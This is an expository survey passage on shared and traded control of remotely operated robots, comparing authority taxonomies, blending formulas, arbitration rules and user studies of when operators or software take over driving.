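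Holter and El-Assady interviewed nine researchers while developing the scheme. The researchers most often suggested adding *who* decides about agency and *when*. Holter and El-Assady added neither, explaining that the system itself allocates agency in most cases. That may be true of the data analysis software they mainly had in mind, but for a remote robot, who decides is one of the most important facts. The scheme would count a robot as "mixed" whether only the operator can switch it to manual or it can switch itself.

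In a review of 134 papers, Zhang and colleagues extended this scheme to distinguish the locus of authority, its dynamics and its granularity, or level of detail. They call the dynamics static if fixed rules or roles assign authority, and dynamic if the assignment depends on the situation. On the search robot, the destination and the turns have different loci of authority, but they have the same dynamics if the operator can take over either at any time.

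Separating the three helps to clarify what an operator means by having "no control". The software may choose the destination, choose the turns, or take over without warning, and each problem needs a different fix. The review is weaker evidence about how common such arrangements are in robotics, because Zhang and colleagues left out work on autonomous navigation, and only 9 of the 106 systems whose AI they could classify took the initiative independently.

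### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Engineers and lawmakers often describe authority by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts, but they disagree on what the positions mean. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), a human "in the loop" must approve every action. In *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), the phrase means that the human contributes as much as the machine or more. Someone who only presses "approve" is in the loop by the first definition but probably not by the second.

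In *Preposition Salad*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) blame such inconsistent terms for confusion about what kind of oversight people intend. In slides on the same work, *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, they expand two broad concepts into 11 specific architectures and show three broad groups: humans supervising AI, AI supervising humans, and teams of both. They argue that policy discussions cover only part of this range.

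The slides include a simulation of one architecture, the human approver. Troops follow a ground robot along a route that may be mined. An AI can check each stretch in one minute, with variable accuracy, while a human expert needs 30 minutes. The approver takes five minutes to review the AI's confidence and sends doubtful stretches to the expert. With the AI alone, the crossing took 76 minutes on average, and the troops hit at least one mine in 20 percent of runs. With the approver, it took 102 minutes and they hit none. With human analysis alone, it took 212 minutes, also without a hit. The simulated expert never led the troops onto a mine, and the result depends on that. It also depends on the AI's stated confidence being a useful guide to its mistakes, because an approver would help much less if the AI were confident when it was wrong.

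Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer what are probably the clearest definitions of *in the loop* and *on the loop*. Their definitions depend on what would happen without the human, not on how close the human is to the decision or how much work they do. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it produces one by default but they can prevent or change it. Baum and Laux compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. On the ten-level scale, the line between the two falls between level 5 (approval) and level 6 (veto). Baum and Laux consider this a change in kind, though it is just one more step on the scale.

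Whether the human is in the loop or on the loop depends on the decision. In Baum and Laux's example of an autonomous vehicle, the human must confirm each lane change, so the human is in the loop for lane changes. The vehicle chooses its route unless the human overrides it, so the human is on the loop for routing. It brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene, but the human may be able to adjust the braking threshold beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as another way of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory. The operator of a search robot could similarly set in advance how close the robot may get to an obstacle, and then have no time to affect any particular stop.

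Neither position guarantees good judgement. A required approval is still a gate if the operator clicks it without looking. Baum and Laux also separate the human's position from whether the human forms an independent opinion. A radiologist who examines a scan alongside an AI's marks can still reach a separate judgement, while a surgeon who sees organs through a computer-generated overlay relies partly on the machine to form one. Remote operators are often closer to the surgeon, because most of what they know about the scene comes from the robot. If the search robot maps a wall in the wrong place and the operator approves a detour based on that map, the operator is fully in the loop but has checked very little.

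### The search robot under three schemes

Suppose the designers of the search robot are considering three versions. The *approval robot* waits for the operator's consent before it takes a detour. The *veto robot* sets off unless the operator objects in time. The *takeover robot* can also take control from an operator who is driving badly, and the operator can take it back. The schemes classify them roughly as follows:

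| Scheme | Approval robot | Veto robot | Takeover robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, after Hughes and Habli | Operator | Operator | Both, or each in turn |
| Function, after Mavridou and colleagues | Shared | Shared | Robot-led |
| Operator's position, after Baum and Laux | In the loop | On the loop | On the loop |

The approval robot and the veto robot differ only in the last row. Hughes and Habli's leadership code is the same for both because the operator is in charge of each. Mavridou and colleagues match their three marks to the ten levels and group levels 5 and 6 as "shared". But if the radio link failed, only the veto robot would set off. A designer who used only the first two schemes could swap one robot for the other without noticing that authority had changed.

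Baum and Laux's distinction has the opposite weakness, because it puts the veto robot and the takeover robot in the same class. Both can move without the operator, and the operator can intervene in both, but only the takeover robot can take the joypad away halfway through a turn. Leadership does change in Hughes and Habli's scheme, but how it changes depends on what leading means. If it means driving, leadership rotates and the team fits none of the five types. If it means being able to take over at any time, as in the football game, the operator and robot both lead at once and the team resembles paired equanimity.

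The takeover robot also shows a tension in the requirements taxonomy. Mavridou and colleagues marked the choice of automation level as human-led only, but their example requirement for that subcategory is that adaptive automation should come in once the user ignores a critical amount of information. Software that follows this requirement changes the level when the human has failed to respond, which is hard to describe as human-led.

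All three robots have one driver at a time. If the search robot used shared control instead, it would stay still until the operator pushed the joypad. By Baum and Laux's definition, the operator would then be in the loop, even if the software determined most of the direction. Describing how much the operator and the software each contributed to the movement requires a number as well as a category.

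## Blending the operator's command with the robot's

In shared control, the operator's push on the joypad does not go straight to the wheels. Software first combines it with a command of its own, often by taking a weighted average:

**u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot**

Here u_human is the operator's command, u_robot is the command the software would give if it were driving alone, and u is the command the motors receive. The authority weight α is the robot's share of control, ranging from 0, when the operator drives alone, to 1, when the robot does.

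Even when the robot's command has a weight of only 0.3, whether the operator is mostly in charge depends on how the software sets that weight and what happens to it when the operator pushes against the robot.

### One cycle of shared control

Suppose the search robot is approaching two doorways, and the operator pushes the joypad forward and slightly left. The software goes through six steps:

1. It reads the joypad: 0.4 metres per second forward, turning left at 10 degrees per second.
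2. It infers the goal. The robot's path so far points to the left doorway.
3. It computes the command that would take the robot to that doorway: 0.6 metres per second, turning left at 30 degrees per second.
4. It sets the authority weight, here α = 0.25.
5. It combines the commands. The speed is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45 metres per second, and the same sum for the turn gives 15 degrees per second.
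6. It returns feedback, on the screen or as a force on the control device, so that the operator can tell what the robot is adding.

The cycle then repeats, usually many times a second. Some systems simplify it by keeping the weight constant. The mobile robot in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses a weight of 0.5, which its designers chose heuristically.

Papers differ on whether α is the human's share or the robot's. In the VFH+ paper and *SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026), it is the human's share, so α = 1 means the operator drives alone. Some other papers use α for something unrelated to authority. All weights here are the robot's share, converted where necessary.

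Operators can receive feedback through the control handles. In *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had people steer a four-millimetre magnetic robot through a model of branching blood vessels. The two handles pushed the operator's hands away from nearby vessel walls and pulled them toward the planned path. Sensors on the handles also measured grip. A neural network used the grip, the video and the distance to the walls to set the weight between the operator's command and the robot's.

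The network learned from 5,000 video frames that three researchers had scored for how much authority the robot should have. The researchers considered the robot's position, the bends and branches ahead, and how much of the view was blocked. They did not consider the operator's grip, so squeezing hard may not return control as reliably as an operator would expect.

### Policy blending

The term "shared control" dates from work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, according to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues. The formula became standard much later. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) proposed it as a general description of robot assistance, which they called policy blending. A policy is a rule that gives a command for each situation.

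They had presented the idea a year earlier in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), where they showed that many existing methods could be written as blends. Some robots, for example, added a force that pushed them away from obstacles, while others took over a grasp once the hand was close to the object. Both fit the formula, with a constant weight for the obstacle force and a weight that jumps from 0 to 1 for the grasp. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) criticised the weighted average as a de facto standard and observed that much of the literature consisted of new heuristics for choosing the weights. Hagenow and colleagues found input blending in 32 of 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, making it the second most common approach after optimisation.

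To help at all, the robot has to know where the operator is going. The simplest guess is the nearest goal, but it ignores where the robot has come from. Dragan and Srinivasa compared it with a method that asks how much of a detour the path so far would be for each goal. Suppose the search robot has driven 5 metres:

| | Left doorway | Right doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance from the start | 4 m | 9 m |
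| Distance still to go | 3 m | 4.5 m |
| Detour if this is the goal | 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 m | 5 + 4.5 − 9 = 0.5 m |

The left doorway is nearer, but an operator heading there would have wasted 4 metres. The method lowers a goal's probability exponentially with the length of the detour. If both doorways were equally likely at the start and each extra metre divides the probability by *e* (about 2.7), the right doorway is now about 97 percent likely. On recordings of real operators, this method identified the correct object for more of each movement than guessing the nearest goal did. It is less reliable when one goal lies behind another, because a small wobble on the way to the nearer goal makes the farther one look more likely.

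Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that the weight on the robot's command should rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction. To test how steeply it should rise, they had eight people guide a robot arm to one of two objects by moving their own arms. In a "timid" mode, the weight grew with confidence but never reached 1. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold. They also varied whether the task was hard and whether the robot's first prediction was right.

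Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong prediction added 30 seconds. Aggressive assistance was much slower than timid assistance when the prediction was wrong, but every participant was faster with it when the prediction was right and the task was hard. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive assistance saves time overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16 percent of cases. That estimate is not very reliable because the study had only eight participants, though small studies are normal in this field. Hagenow and colleagues found a median of 10 participants.

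Some participants in the aggressive mode didn't realise that the robot had full control, because they were following its motion and it was doing what they wanted. When the robot predicted the wrong goal, participants soon noticed and moved against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. In this design, operators could prevail because they could change the robot's prediction of their goal.

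### Setting the weight from doubt about the goal

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for a warehouse robot arm. The operator moves the arm with a game controller while watching a screen, and an eye tracker records where the operator looks. The software first treats six objects as equally likely goals, then updates their probabilities from the direction of the joystick and from each steady gaze of at least a tenth of a second.

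The software weights the two commands using the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, scaled so that it is 1 when all six objects are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The operator's share is the scaled entropy, and the robot's share is the rest. If one object has a probability of 90 percent and the others share the remainder equally, the robot's share is about 0.73.

The system blends the commands using model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, starts to carry them out and plans again. The controller penalises a plan for straying from the operator's commanded position and from the likely goals, in proportion to the two shares. The plan must also stay within speed limits and keep the robot away from obstacles.

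Twenty people each used this system and two others, A and B, to pick three items from a box in a given order. System A weighted its help by the distance to each object. System B knew the goal in advance but helped only when the gripper came close.

| Average per item | Goal uncertainty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.4 s | 24.7 s | 11.2 s |
| Path of the gripper | 0.47 m | 2.37 m | 0.84 m |
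| Joystick input (summed) | 19.7 | 108.1 | 49.8 |
| "I felt I was in control" (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 3.10 | 5.80 |

The differences in time, path and input were all statistically significant. They do not show how much the method improves on plain teleoperation, which nobody tested. System A may also have been a weak baseline, because a distance rule works poorly when items are close together, as they were here. Genua and colleagues had not yet tested how much the eye tracker contributes.

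The robot's average share was 0.68 with goal uncertainty and 0.23 with System B, but participants felt about equally in control of both. People may judge control by whether the robot goes where they want, which would make the rating a poor measure of authority. Participants were also told which item to pick, so the task was a weak test of what happens when an operator changes their mind after the robot has become certain of the goal. At that point the operator's position has almost no weight in the plan, and the joystick and gaze matter mainly as evidence about the goal.

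The entropy rule has another weakness when exactly two objects are plausible. If each has a probability of 50 percent, the scaled entropy is only 0.39, so the robot gets a share of 0.61 even though it can't tell which object to fetch. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the robot's part of the plan then pulls toward the midpoint between the objects, where there may be nothing to pick up.

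### Setting the weight from doubt about what the robot sees

A robot can be certain of the goal but wrong about where things are, so Lee and colleagues base the blending weight on how reliable the robot's perception is. Their system, SPIRIT, is a robot arm on a platform that hangs from a crane and steadies itself with propellers. They designed it for refineries, where it might close a valve without anyone nearby.

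A neural network compares the robot's 3D measurements with a digital model of the plant to locate the valve, and a statistical method estimates how uncertain the result is. While the uncertainty stays below a threshold, the robot's share is 0.5, and the operator feels a force guiding the arm toward the valve. Above the threshold, the share drops to 0 and the operator works without guidance. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at the highest uncertainty they found in normal conditions.

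Fifteen people with little or no teleoperation experience used the system to grasp a valve they could not see directly. One set of trials measured the benefit of assistance, and another simulated a perception failure by shaking the guidance back and forth ten times a second.

| Condition | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Video only, no assistance | 87% | 160 s |
| Force feedback and 3D display, no assistance | 93% | 149 s |
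| SPIRIT | 100% | 62 s |
| Failed perception, guidance stays on | 40% | 335 s |
| Failed perception, SPIRIT | 100% | 78 s |

The success rates in the first three rows differ by only one or two of the 15 participants, so the time saved is the better evidence for assistance. The gap in the last two rows is much larger. Lee and colleagues think a real failure could be worse than the simulated one, because a sudden error in the valve's estimated position might make the arm hit something.

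The experiment shows that removing bad guidance helps, but it gives less evidence about whether the robot will notice every kind of bad guidance. Lee and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate by adding random noise to the measurements, including during demonstrations on a mock-up plant, and it detected those failures. The search robot's mistake about the plastic sheet is different because its laser measures the sheet accurately, so a method that detects poor measurements might not reduce the robot's share of control.

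SPIRIT's display shows the uncertainty and the current weight, and the operator can turn the assistance on or off with a foot pedal. The software normally sets the weight, but the pedal gives the operator final authority over it. The pedal only helps if the operator can do the task unaided, a limitation Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the average hits the obstacle

Suppose the search robot is driving toward a concrete column 2 metres ahead. The operator steers 30 degrees to the left, and the software steers 30 degrees to the right, both at 0.5 metres per second. Either command would take the robot safely past the column.

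With α = 0.5, the sideways parts of the commands cancel, so the robot drives straight at the column at 0.43 metres per second and hits it in less than five seconds. Each command is safe on its own, but the two steer around opposite sides of the column, so their average leads into it.

Giving one command slightly more weight than the other does not solve the problem. If the robot's centre has to be 0.6 metres to one side to clear the column, every weight between about 0.24 and 0.76 causes a collision. A separate safety function might stop the robot in time, but the robot would still have to get past the column.

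An equal share causes a different problem if the operator tries to back away while the software drives forward at the same speed. The commands cancel and the robot stands still, although neither command was to stop. Letting go of the joypad doesn't help, because half of the software's command still reaches the wheels. Neither party has final authority in such a conflict, since each can block the other's command but can't get its own carried out.

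Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a blend cannot trap the operator permanently unless the robot's command opposes every input with exactly the weight needed to cancel it. So the operator can nearly always find some input that moves the robot. The theorem does not guarantee that the robot will move where the operator wants or miss the column.

A guaranteed minimum share of control may not be enough for the operator to overrule the robot. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) limits the robot's share to 0.8 so that the human always has some control, and Wang and colleagues limit it to 0.9. If the operator and the robot command opposite directions at 0.5 metres per second and the robot's share is 0.8, the operator only slows the robot, which still moves in its chosen direction at 0.3 metres per second. Unless the shares change in response, whoever has more than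 half sets the direction when two equally strong commands directly oppose each other.

### Ways to resolve the conflict

One remedy is to reduce the robot's share when the two commands disagree. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested this on a robot arm driven by a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their rule depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

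**α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))**

When the operator's and robot's commands point the same way, the robot's share of the blend is nearly 1, and when they are opposite it is nearly 0. Researchers compared this rule with a fixed equal blend and with a "takeover" rule that gives the operator full control as soon as the joystick moves. Under all three rules, the robot drives alone when the operator gives no input. Fourteen people tried the methods in simulation, and 13 of them also tried them on a real arm.

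| Success rate | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Operator alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, the equal blend was no better than having no robot assistance. Zhou, Yang and colleagues think this is probably because one task required the operator to keep moving against the robot. On the real arm, the equal blend did nearly as well as the agreement rule, so it may be adequate where conflicts are rare or brief.

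Under the agreement rule, the robot can still hit the column. If the operator and the robot each steer 30 degrees to opposite sides, their commands are 60 degrees apart and the rule gives the robot a share of 0.95, so it passes on the side it chose. If each steers 60 degrees, the robot's share falls to 0.05 and it passes on the operator's side. At 45 degrees each, the commands are at right angles, the share is exactly 0.5, and the robot drives straight ahead into the column. Zhou, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about which way to go round an obstacle can cause a collision. The rule also gives an operator who steers gently less authority than one who steers sharply, which is not obvious from the joypad.

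*BlenDAgger* (2026) uses more signals, increasing the operator's share when the commands diverge, when the robot is uncertain or when the operator pushes hard. It sets separate weights for horizontal movement, height and rotation, so an operator can correct a gripper's height and leave the rest to the robot. It also changes the weights gradually, which gives the operator time to react. At the column, though, a gradual change would pass through weights that cause a collision, so it would have to start early. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) addresses the timing by giving the human more authority at decision points, such as where there are several ways round an obstacle.

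Other designers avoid averaging motor commands. Jiang's *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* combines the two inputs earlier, when the software selects the next point to drive to. In a study with a robotic wheelchair, this method was more responsive than policy blending, and users were more satisfied. At the column, it would work as long as the software selects a point on one side instead of averaging a left point with a right one.

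In *policy shaping*, the software takes the operator's command into account and issues the only command that reaches the motors. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) notes that this avoids the drawbacks of blending but needs more computation, and that users have found it less comfortable even where it performed better. Policy shaping also gives the software final authority over every movement, unless the designers add an override.

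The takeover rule removes the conflict by ignoring the robot whenever the operator acts. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes such switching as blending with a weight that jumps between 0 and 1. Switching never averages a left command with a right one, but the operator loses the robot's help when intervening.

### Does sharing work better than switching?

Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, compared the two with a simulated telepresence robot, which lets a person look around a distant place through its camera. Participants wore virtual reality headsets and guided the robot through a forest with pools of toxic waste. The robot could drive to its destination by itself but could not detect the pools, so participants had to steer it around them. Their commands took effect after a one-second delay.

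In the switching condition, participants could press a button and steer directly. In the shared condition, the robot always did the steering, and participants used the joystick to indicate how far to the left or right its path should move. The planner then lowered the penalty for driving on that side and found a new route. This is another way to avoid averaging, because if something blocks the middle of the new route, the planner favours the side the operator chose.

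Twenty people completed each of two experiments. In the second, they also had to spot animals on the way, and a clicking sound replaced the green glow that had marked the pools.

| Average | Sharing, exp. 1 | Switching, exp. 1 | Sharing, exp. 2 | Switching, exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 48.5 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Radiation exposure | 55.4 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Time | 283 s | 287 s | 324 s | 335 s |
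| Feeling of control | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.45 | 5.65 |
| Participants who preferred it | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Because the experiments could have been too small to detect a difference, Kalliokoski and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference. Most were around 0.2, meaning that the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference. The evidence for no difference was weakest for radiation exposure in the second experiment, where the factor was 0.35. In that experiment, people who preferred switching and people who preferred sharing also scored about the same on a questionnaire measuring trait locus of control, but with ten people in each group, the test could have missed a modest link.

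The shared condition did not blend motor commands, so these results do not show that blending is as good as switching. They also come from a simulation with one length of delay, and the study had no condition in which participants drove without the robot's help. The search for animals was meant to test whether sharing frees attention for other work, but the comparison covered workload ratings and driving, not how many animals people found.

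The two conditions gave the operator very different authority. With switching, the operator could override the robot's steering at any time, while with sharing, the operator could slow or stop the robot but could not steer it through anything the planner had marked as an obstacle. If the planner had misclassified a plastic sheet as a wall, only the operator with the switch could have driven through it. Only the participants could detect the hazards in the experiment, so this kind of conflict never arose, which may be why the two kinds of control felt so similar.

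## Switching control between operator and robot

In traded control, the operator and the robot take turns driving. Designers have to decide who or what can start each switch.

### Who may start a switch

There are three possibilities:

- In **human-initiative control**, only the operator can switch between driving and letting the robot drive.
- In **robot-initiative control**, only the software can. The operator drives when the software hands over control, and can neither take it nor refuse it.
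- In **mixed-initiative control**, either can switch at any time.

Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, define an initiative as any element of a mission, from moving the wheels to setting the goals. They call it mixed only if the human and the robot each have the authority to take it over from the other. Many systems described as mixed-initiative do not meet this definition. In a planning tool for the Mars Exploration Rovers, for example, the user triggered every planning operation. In one rescue system, the robot looked for victims while the operator drove, and neither could take over the other's job.

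Jiang and Arkin classify the systems by what the operator and robot can take over from each other, how the robot decides when to take over, and how the two coordinate the handover. A robot may react directly to a sensor reading, such as an obstacle ahead, or weigh whether intervening would do more good than harm. It may announce the change, rely on the operator to anticipate it, or do neither. In most of the systems they surveyed, the operator and robot could take over only one element, usually the robot's motion, and had no procedure for the handover.

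Under human-initiative control, the operator has final authority over who drives, and under robot-initiative control, the software does. Under mixed-initiative control, neither has it unless the designers add another rule.

### Measuring a lack of progress

Operators can usually see when a robot is stuck, but software needs something to measure. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, describe a switcher that compares the robot's progress with an ideal. They call it "expert-guided", although the expert is a route planner and not a person. It works in five steps:

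1. The operator chooses a destination.
2. The planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving toward it. It uses an idealised map without sensor noise or unexpected obstacles.
3. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed from the planner's speed. The difference is the error, *e*, which can be at most 0.1 metres per second.
4. It averages the error over time, so that a short pause has little effect.
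5. If the averaged error is large and the robot isn't reversing, the software switches to whichever mode is not in use.

The average, *E*, gives recent errors more weight than old ones:

**E(new) = s · e + (1 − s) · E(old)**

The smoothing factor *s* is 0.06 and is unrelated to the authority weight in blended control. An error counts as large from about 0.07 metres per second. Chiou and colleagues replayed recordings of people who could switch modes themselves, and chose the two values that best reproduced when those people switched. The finished switcher uses fuzzy logic, in which an error can be partly "medium" and partly "large", but a sharp threshold at 0.07 shows how it behaves.

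Suppose the operator stops driving to answer the radio, so the error is 0.1 at every update. In a second case, the operator stops for only five updates and then drives as fast as the planner expects.

| Updates since the stop | Average error, operator stays away | Average error, operator resumes after 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| 15 | 0.060 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.011 |

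In the first case, the software takes over at the twentieth update, which is after four seconds at five updates per second. In the second case, it never takes over. An operator who is always 0.05 metres per second too slow would keep control indefinitely, because the average can't exceed that constant error.

The switcher makes an exception for reversing because a robot backing out of a corner makes no progress toward its goal, but taking over halfway through could cause a collision. It has no similar exception for other manoeuvres. It also doesn't estimate whether the other party would drive better. Chiou and colleagues explicitly assume that the other party would, and that the operator is willing both to give up control and to accept it.

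### Switching compared with a single mode

The recordings came from an earlier experiment at the University of Birmingham. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) compared human-initiative control of a simulated robot with two setups that did not allow switching between control modes. They analysed data from 23 people, who each drove the robot through a maze and back three times. In one run participants could use only a joypad, in another they could only click destinations, and in the third they could switch between the two by pressing a button.

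Each run included a puzzle about rotated shapes and a stretch of noisy laser readings, and participants had to give the puzzle priority over driving.

| Average | Joypad only | Clicking only | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 430 s | 484 s | 414 s |
| Collisions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Participants were significantly faster when they could switch than in either single mode, and they had as few collisions as when the robot drove itself. When they drove with the joypad, most collisions happened while they were also trying to solve the puzzle. Switching was more work than clicking, probably because participants had to keep deciding who should drive. Some called it more stressful but also more fun, and many preferred it.

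The experiment's design favoured switching, since the two disturbances came in different parts of the maze and everyone had practised dealing with them. It still shows that trained operators can recognise when to hand over, though they don't all do it in the same way. One operator in Chiou's *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (2017) switched 37 times in a run, briefly taking the joypad wherever he thought the robot was driving badly, such as at sharp corners.

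### Letting the software switch too

Seven months later, 16 of the same people drove through the simulated maze again, once with robot-initiative control and once with mixed-initiative control. Chiou and colleagues compared these runs with the participants' earlier ones.

| Average | Human-initiative | Robot-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 419 s | 392 s | 374 s |
| Time for the puzzle | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
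| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Both new arrangements did better than human-initiative control on time, puzzle speed and workload. But every participant had used human-initiative control first, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The comparison between the two new arrangements is fairer because their order varied. Mixed-initiative control was significantly faster, by 18 seconds, so the operator's freedom to switch seems to have helped.

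On average, the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches under mixed-initiative control. Its main benefit may have been to reassure participants, one of whom said that even a completely neglected robot would "at least" do "something meaningful".

Judging by the number of switches, people also seem to switch for reasons other than improving performance. Those who switched often in the first experiment did so again in the second, with a correlation of 0.85, while the software made about three switches when it alone controlled switching. Habit and personality may partly explain this, and a separate Birmingham study in 2021 measured trust and trait locus of control.

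### When both want to drive

The advantage was less clear outside the simulator. Chiou and colleagues had 12 people search part of a university building with a real robot. Participants had to find hazard signs and stuffed animals, which represented living and dead victims, and mark everything on a floor plan. An unexpected box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office. Everyone used all three kinds of control, in varying order.

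| Average | Joypad only | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 366 s | 328 s | 350 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Human-initiative control was significantly faster than the joypad alone. The time for mixed-initiative control did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment doesn't show that letting the software switch slowed participants down. But the software sometimes took control when participants didn't want it to. Some drove up to a hazard sign to read it, while the planner's goal was the middle of the room. The software measured a lack of progress and took over, and the participants took control back to finish what they were doing. Several said that the switcher felt intrusive, and others that it was unnecessary because pressing the button was easy enough.

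The software started 3.4 switches per run, and runs with more of these switches took longer. With 12 participants, it's hard to tell whether conflicts slowed people down or the software intervened more often for people who were already slow.

The search robot could have the same trouble at the plastic sheet, even without a stubborn operator. The planner's map has no wall there, so the planner predicts that the robot will keep moving. When the robot stops, the error grows and the software gives the operator control. If the operator studies the video for a while, the robot still makes no progress. The software then takes control back, and the robot drives up to the sheet and stops again.

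A better switcher would need information about what the operator is doing and where the operator wants to go. *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (2021) adds a computer vision system that estimates from video whether the operator is free to attend to the robot, since there is little point in giving control to an operator who is busy with something else, such as drawing on a floor plan.

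*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) goes further with a switcher called HierEMICS. It estimates the operator's attention from head direction and infers which destination the operator is driving toward. It then applies seven rules, ranked by how critical the situation is, to determine whether to switch control. Inferring the destination could help with the hazard sign, because the switcher need not treat driving toward a new destination as a failure to reach the old one.

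In a simulated test with 13 people, HierEMICS led to fewer conflicts, switches and collisions than the original switcher, but did not significantly reduce the time taken. The paper gives the p-value for collisions as 0.23, which would not be significant, but this is probably a typo because the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.023. The result is encouraging for safety, but head direction is only a rough guide to attention because an operator can face the screen while thinking about a radio message.

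### When people choose to intervene

Automatic switching may also leave operators less aware of what is going on, because they have less reason to keep watching if they don't have to decide when to take over. A Bar-Ilan University study, *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), compared human-initiated with robot-initiated switching in a simulated office while participants also did a second task. Robot-initiated switching was more efficient and less work, but human-initiated switching gave participants better situation awareness, meaning they felt they knew more about what was happening around the robot and what was likely to happen next.

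That is useful only if the operator intervenes at a good time and in a good way. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 11 novices, 11 people of intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators. Participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems and could intervene once in each by placing a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

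The robot's movements before each intervention were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same difficulties, such as a narrow passage, a dead end or a steep slope. After the session, Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation from each intervention to see how much of the tunnels the robot would have explored.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators. They tended to react to obvious signs, such as the robot standing still near a wall, while experienced operators gave it more time to recover. Experienced operators also directed the robot away from the trouble, whereas in one tunnel system novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage.

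The robot explored more after interventions by intermediate and experienced operators than it did alone. Interventions by novices made no significant difference. In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better without human help because it was coping well until late in the mission. Waiting to intervene was not always right either, because the robot eventually chose the wrong tunnel there and only a few participants noticed.

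Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates only 4.2. A robot that yielded control to the most confident person would often yield it to a novice. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help, which would at least spare operators from guessing when it was stuck.

The study has only five experienced operators. People who know they can intervene just once may also wait longer to do so. The analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the p-values for the differences are probably too small.

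### When there is no time to ask

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine may need to take control without permission when even an expert would react too late. Their example is a driver who hasn't braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. The computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes itself.

A warning prevents the accident only if three things go right. The computer has to recognise the danger (with probability *D*), recognise that the driver isn't braking (*N*), and get the driver to respond properly and in time (*R*):

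**Chance of prevention with a warning = D × N × R**

**Chance of prevention with automatic braking = D × N**

Since *R* can't exceed 1, automatic braking is at least as good at preventing the accident, even when the computer's judgement is imperfect. The calculation assumes that the computer's two judgements fail independently and that the brakes work when it applies them.

The disadvantage of automatic braking is that a false alarm may get the car hit from behind, whereas an unnecessary warning mainly reduces the driver's trust. False alarms are equally likely with both. The computer could reduce them by waiting for more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

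Remote operation shortens that time further. If the search robot is moving at one metre per second when its laser detects an open stairwell 1.5 metres ahead, and messages take 300 milliseconds each way, the operator has at most 0.9 seconds to respond.

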